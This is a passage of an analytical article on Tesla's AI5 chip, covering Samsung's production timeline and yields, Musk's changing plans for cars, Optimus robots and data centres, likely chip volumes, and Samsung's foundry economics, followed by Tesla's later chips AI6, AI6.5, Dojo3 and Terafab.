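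Building up that stock could take months. Suppose Samsung starts by processing 2,000 AI5 wafers a month and each board carries one chip. At a 60 per cent yield, it would make about 158,000 good chips a month and need roughly two months to make enough for 300,000 boards. At a 20 per cent yield, it would make about 52,000 a month and need almost six months. The wait would be longer if Tesla also used some of the chips in robots or data centres. Tesla could therefore meet its mid-2027 target for volume production and still have no AI5 cars for sale at the end of that year.

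## 2027 and after: where the chips are to go, and what they mean for Tesla and Samsung

When Musk first promised AI5 in June 2024, he said Tesla would put it in all of its cars as well as in Optimus. By April 2026 cars had become a lower priority. On the results call of 22 April, a week after Musk announced the tape-out, an investor asked whether Tesla still planned to put AI5 in its vehicles. According to notes by Dolphin Research, an investment research group, Musk replied that AI5 would go into Optimus and data centres. He said it would go into cars later, because AI4 appeared sufficient to drive far more safely than a person. Tesla North's *Tesla Shifts AI5 Focus to Optimus and Data Centres* (2026) reports that he no longer considered the chip a "pressing issue" for cars.

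### Robots first, cars much later

Musk has put Optimus first in every later statement, but he has been less consistent about cars. On 22 November he wrote on X, "It's going to Optimus. Cars will remain at AI4", which Faisal took to mean that AI5 would not come to cars at all. Eleven days later, at Tesla's shareholder meeting, Musk said Tesla would gradually move its cars to AI5 in a few years because AI4 uses an old manufacturing process. IT之家's *马斯克：特斯拉AI4芯片潜力还没榨干，AI5先给Optimus人形机器人用* (2026) adds that AI6 and AI7 might follow. In July IT之家 had similarly reported that Tesla would put AI5 in cars only once it was no longer practical to keep making AI4. Tesla will therefore most likely use AI5 in robots and data centres in 2027 and in cars around 2029 or later.

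Musk has said less about the data centres. EconoTimes reports that he named Tesla's AI training clusters, alongside Optimus, as the first to get AI5. The chip could be useful in those clusters even though its memory is slow for a data-centre part. Tesla trains Optimus partly by having it practise in simulation, and much of that work is running the robot's network, which Tesla designed AI5 to do.

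凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026) reports that Musk told the shareholder meeting to expect volume production of AI5 in the second quarter of 2027 and large-scale production of the Optimus robot in about the fourth. If both dates hold, Tesla will have AI5 chips in quantity about six months before it can build robots in quantity. It could put the surplus in data centres or keep it in stock. Because of this gap, a delay of a few months at Taylor would also do less harm than Musk's dates for the chip alone suggest.

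### The stopgap versions of AI4

Tesla planned an improved AI4 for the years before its cars get AI5. Musk called it "AI4 Plus" on the April call, IT之家 calls it AI4.1 or AI4+, and Faisal calls it AI4.5. These are probably the same chip, because each is described as having about twice the memory and about 10 per cent more computing power. Musk said in July that production would start around mid-2027, according to Faisal. In December, The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles* reported that Tesla had cancelled the chip. The report is unconfirmed, but if it is correct, Tesla's cars will stay on the present AI4 until they get AI5.

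The Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel, began carrying passengers in Austin on 3 September 2026. Its computer is a version of AI4. Model 3情报's *特斯拉网约车或搭载新款 HW4.0+ 芯片* (2026) relayed a rumour from the website Not a Tesla App that production Cybercabs have 64 GB of memory, compared with 32 GB in the Model 3 and Model Y. That computer can't contain the chip Musk expected in mid-2027. Tesla may have paired the existing processor with more memory, which requires a new circuit board but no new chip.

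**Cars may not need AI5.** Musk told shareholders that Tesla's driving software runs about ten times more efficiently on AI4 than it did at the start of 2025. Version 15 of the software, which Tesla began sending to North American cars on 21 November, uses a network with about ten times as many parameters as version 14 and still runs on AI4. Loading ten times as many parameters would normally take ten times as long, so Tesla presumably stores them in a shorter number format or uses only some of them for each image. Tesla's robotaxis had driven almost 3.2 million km without a driver by the end of September, according to 苏. This is good evidence that the AI4 generation can drive unsupervised in a limited area, but weaker evidence that it can do so in privately owned cars, which are not confined to one area. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reports that Tesla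 staff still move stuck Cybercabs remotely.

Several facts support the view that AI5's delays forced Tesla to use the stopgaps. In 2024 Musk wanted AI5 in every new Tesla by about the end of 2025, which would have made little sense if he already thought AI4 was enough. The Cybercab entered service at least six months before AI5 could be available in volume, so Tesla could not have launched it with the new chip. Tesla also needs a stock of finished boards before it can switch its car production, which is a supply problem. If AI4 had plenty of spare capacity, Tesla would have had less reason to plan a version with twice the memory.

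Musk has also been wrong before about what hardware self-driving requires. In April 2019 he said that every Tesla then in production had the hardware it needed for full self-driving. Those cars had Hardware 3, and on the April 2026 call he said they would need an upgrade to AI4 to drive unsupervised. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that in October Tesla skipped a popular shareholder question about those upgrades while promising unsupervised driving in customers' cars in 2027.

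A third explanation is the price of memory, which Musk blames for doubling the cost of AI4. A single AI5 chip has 72 GB of memory, more than twice as much as a whole AI4 computer, and a computer with two would have 144 GB. Putting AI5 in cars in 2027 would be expensive even if Tesla had enough chips.

AI5's delay explains why the Cybercab launched on AI4, but not why Musk wants cars to stay on AI4 for years after AI5 reaches volume production. Cost and improved software probably matter more for that decision. A useful test of whether AI4 is enough will come around the second quarter of 2027, when Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, expects the first customer-owned cars to join the robotaxi fleet.

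### One of the most produced AI chips ever?

Musk made this prediction in his tape-out post of 15 April, a week before he said that cars would have to wait. The delay for cars makes the prediction much harder to fulfil.

Tesla built vehicles at a rate of about 1.86 million a year in the third quarter of 2026. Its robot plans are larger but much less certain. It has installed most of a production line in Fremont, California, with a planned capacity of 1 million robots a year, or 20,000 a week. In October Musk said it would take at least another year to reach that rate. *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026) gives a long-term capacity of 10 million robots a year for a second line in Texas.

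The table assumes one AI5 per robot. Tesla has not said whether a car would have one or two.

| Case | Calculation | AI5 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2027, training robots only | Upper end of Musk's plan for 10,000 to 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 2027, Fremont at full speed from October | 20,000 + 13 weeks × 20,000 | 280,000 |
| Fremont at full speed for a year | 1 million robots | 1 million a year |
| A 400 MW data centre | 250 to 800 W per chip, plus a quarter for cooling and other equipment | 0.4 to 1.3 million, once |
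| All cars, at the present rate | 1.86 million cars with one or two chips | 1.9 or 3.7 million a year |
| Every long-term target met | 5 million cars (Tesla's goal for 2030) and 11 million robots, one chip each | 16 million a year |

The second row is very optimistic, because Musk expects work on problems with the robot's design, reliability and software to last until about the end of 2027. The size in the data-centre row is based on the 400 MW of training capacity that Tesla planned to have by the end of 2026. Tesla has not announced an AI5 data centre of that size.

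For comparison, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips in total and had shipped 6 million of the newer Blackwell chips in four quarters. He counted each of the two dies in a Blackwell package as a separate chip. The Fremont line would need four years at full speed to use 4 million AI5 chips. Tesla's AI4 volume is also high, at about 3.7 million chips a year, with two in each car.

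Musk's claim is therefore plausible only if Tesla switches its cars to AI5 and keeps making the chip for several years, or if robot production grows about as fast as he hopes. The claim must also exclude phones, because Apple sells more than 200 million iPhones a year, each with a neural accelerator in its processor, and AI5 will not come close to that number.

### Why a chip in a robot adds less computing capacity

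Chip counts also exaggerate how much AI5 would add to the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks sales of data-centre chips, estimated in January 2026 that the chips sold by then had the computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, and the total has grown considerably since. If AI5 is ten times as fast as AI4, it has about 60 per cent of an H100's raw speed, so a million AI5 chips would equal about 600,000 H100s, or 4 per cent of Epoch AI's January figure.

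Even that is too generous for chips in cars and robots. An owner who drives for an hour a day uses the car's computer 4 per cent of the time, and while the car is moving, its chips are needed for driving and can't take on other work. A data-centre operator can keep its chips busy day and night with requests from many customers. It can also process those requests in large batches, which uses memory bandwidth far more efficiently than a robot's batch size of one.

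The connections between cars are also far slower than those in a data centre. When a model is too large for one chip, a data centre splits it across many, which must constantly exchange results. An H100 can exchange up to 900 GB a second with other chips. A parked car with a 100-megabit internet connection can manage 0.0125 GB a second, which is 72,000 times slower. On the October 2025 call, Musk suggested that Tesla could one day use idle cars as a distributed computer, and imagined 100 million of them with a kilowatt of computing each. Such a fleet could handle many small, separate jobs, but it could not train a large model efficiently. An AI5 chip in one of Tesla's data centres would add to general computing capacity, although its slow memory would limit it on large language models.

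### What the order means for Samsung

Samsung's foundry is part of its non-memory chip business, which also designs phone processors and image sensors. *三星已完成特斯拉AI5芯片流片* (赵, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, puts that business's expected loss for the second quarter of 2026 at about 600 billion won. Samsung can easily afford this, since it is less than 1 per cent of the company's total operating profit for the quarter. That profit was about 89.4 trillion won, of which memory chips earned about 84 trillion. But without customers, the foundry cannot justify the advanced factories it is building, or learn to run them.

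AI5 is the first very large commercial order for Samsung's 2nm process. A large order spreads a fab's fixed costs over more wafers and gives engineers more defects to trace. A good yield on AI5 would also be much better evidence for data-centre customers than a good yield on a phone chip, because data-centre chips are usually at least as large as AI5.

赵 cites analysts who think the non-memory business could become profitable once deliveries to Tesla begin in 2027. Tesla's orders alone are unlikely to achieve that. Spread evenly over its term, the $16.5 billion contract is worth about 670 billion won a quarter, only slightly more than the second-quarter loss, so almost all of that revenue would have to be profit to close the gap. Depreciation of Taylor's equipment will also begin with the first deliveries, which could make the foundry's results worse. If that equipment cost $15 billion, for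 example, depreciation would be $3 billion a year for five years, compared with about $2 billion a year in revenue from Tesla.

The contract also looks large compared with the likely demand for AI5 in robots. At $20,000 a wafer and a 60 per cent yield, $2 billion a year would pay for about 100,000 wafers, or nearly 8 million AI5 chips. A million robots a year would need fewer than 13,000 wafers, worth about $250 million, and TSMC would make some of them. The contract therefore makes sense only if Tesla also buys large numbers of chips for cars or data centres, or if most of the money is for AI6. Musk wrote in July 2025 that $16.5 billion was the minimum and that actual output would probably be several times higher, but Samsung's public filing does not commit Tesla to the higher output.

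Samsung's other customers may matter more in the short term. In early July, Wallstreetcn reported in two headlines that the foundry had made a profit in June, its first in three years, and that its order backlog had reached 50 trillion won. Tesla's contract could account for up to 46 per cent of that backlog. The June profit probably came from older processes, since Samsung had not yet started making AI5 in volume. 황 reported that Samsung's 4nm lines were running close to full capacity. The foundry's results improved again in the third quarter, but Samsung does not publish the foundry's profit separately.

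Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, may become another large customer. IT之家 reported in July that Anthropic might have Samsung manufacture an AI chip of its own design. The headline about the backlog listed Anthropic with Tesla and Meta, as if it had already placed an order, but Samsung has not confirmed one. A deal would be valuable because a company that runs AI models in data centres could need many more wafers in 2027 than Tesla needs for its robots.

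### AI6, AI6.5, Dojo3 and Terafab

Tesla made compromises in AI5's design to finish it sooner, according to Mujtaba in *Tesla Pulls 2nm AI Chip Production Onto US Soil*. AI6 is meant to correct them. Samsung is to make AI6 in Texas on a 2nm process. The chip is planned to have twice AI5's performance and use a newer type of memory, LPDDR6. HardverFokusz.hu puts its memory capacity at 144 GB, twice AI5's. After a reported delay of about six months, mass production would start in the fourth quarter of 2027 at the earliest.

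TSMC is to make AI6.5, a further improvement, on its own 2nm process in Arizona. Mujtaba expects both chips between 2027 and 2029. AI6.5 is unlikely to come early in that period, because Taiwan's export rules are expected to keep TSMC's 2nm production at home until at least 2028. Tesla plans to use a large share of the accelerators in both chips for on-chip SRAM. Data in the SRAM would move about ten times as fast as data from the memory packages, which would reduce AI5's main weakness.

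Dojo3 is a planned successor to the training processor that Tesla abandoned in August 2025. Musk said in January 2026 that Tesla would restart the project because AI5's design was in good shape. He has given no production date.

Terafab, the chip factory that Tesla and SpaceX are planning in Austin, is a much larger project. Cailian Press reports that it could cost more than $100 billion. On the October 2026 call, Musk said Tesla would begin setting up equipment in the first half of 2027, make a first test chip around May or June, and produce useful chips in volume in the third quarter of 2028. By the December shareholder meeting, the target for volume production had moved to the end of 2028. Even that seems optimistic, since Tesla has never run a chip factory. Samsung, which has made chips for decades, took almost five years to get from announcing the Taylor fab to trial production, though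 it spent part of that time waiting for customers. Samsung and TSMC will therefore almost certainly make all of AI5's early volume. Tesla eventually wants to move its chips to Terafab, so Samsung could lose some of this work in the 2030s, although its contract runs until the end of 2033.

If AI6 arrives on time, AI5 will be Tesla's most advanced chip for only about six months. It could remain important for much longer, because Tesla does not replace its chips quickly. AI4 first appeared in cars in February 2023 and, on Musk's current plan, will still be in new ones in 2028. AI5 could replace it in new cars once AI5 is older and cheaper. But Faisal reports that Tesla is considering both AI5 and AI6 for its next car computer, so it could skip AI5 in cars. If it does, two years of full production at Fremont and a 400 MW data centre would use at most about 3.3 million AI5 chips, fewer than the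 number of Hopper chips Nvidia sold.
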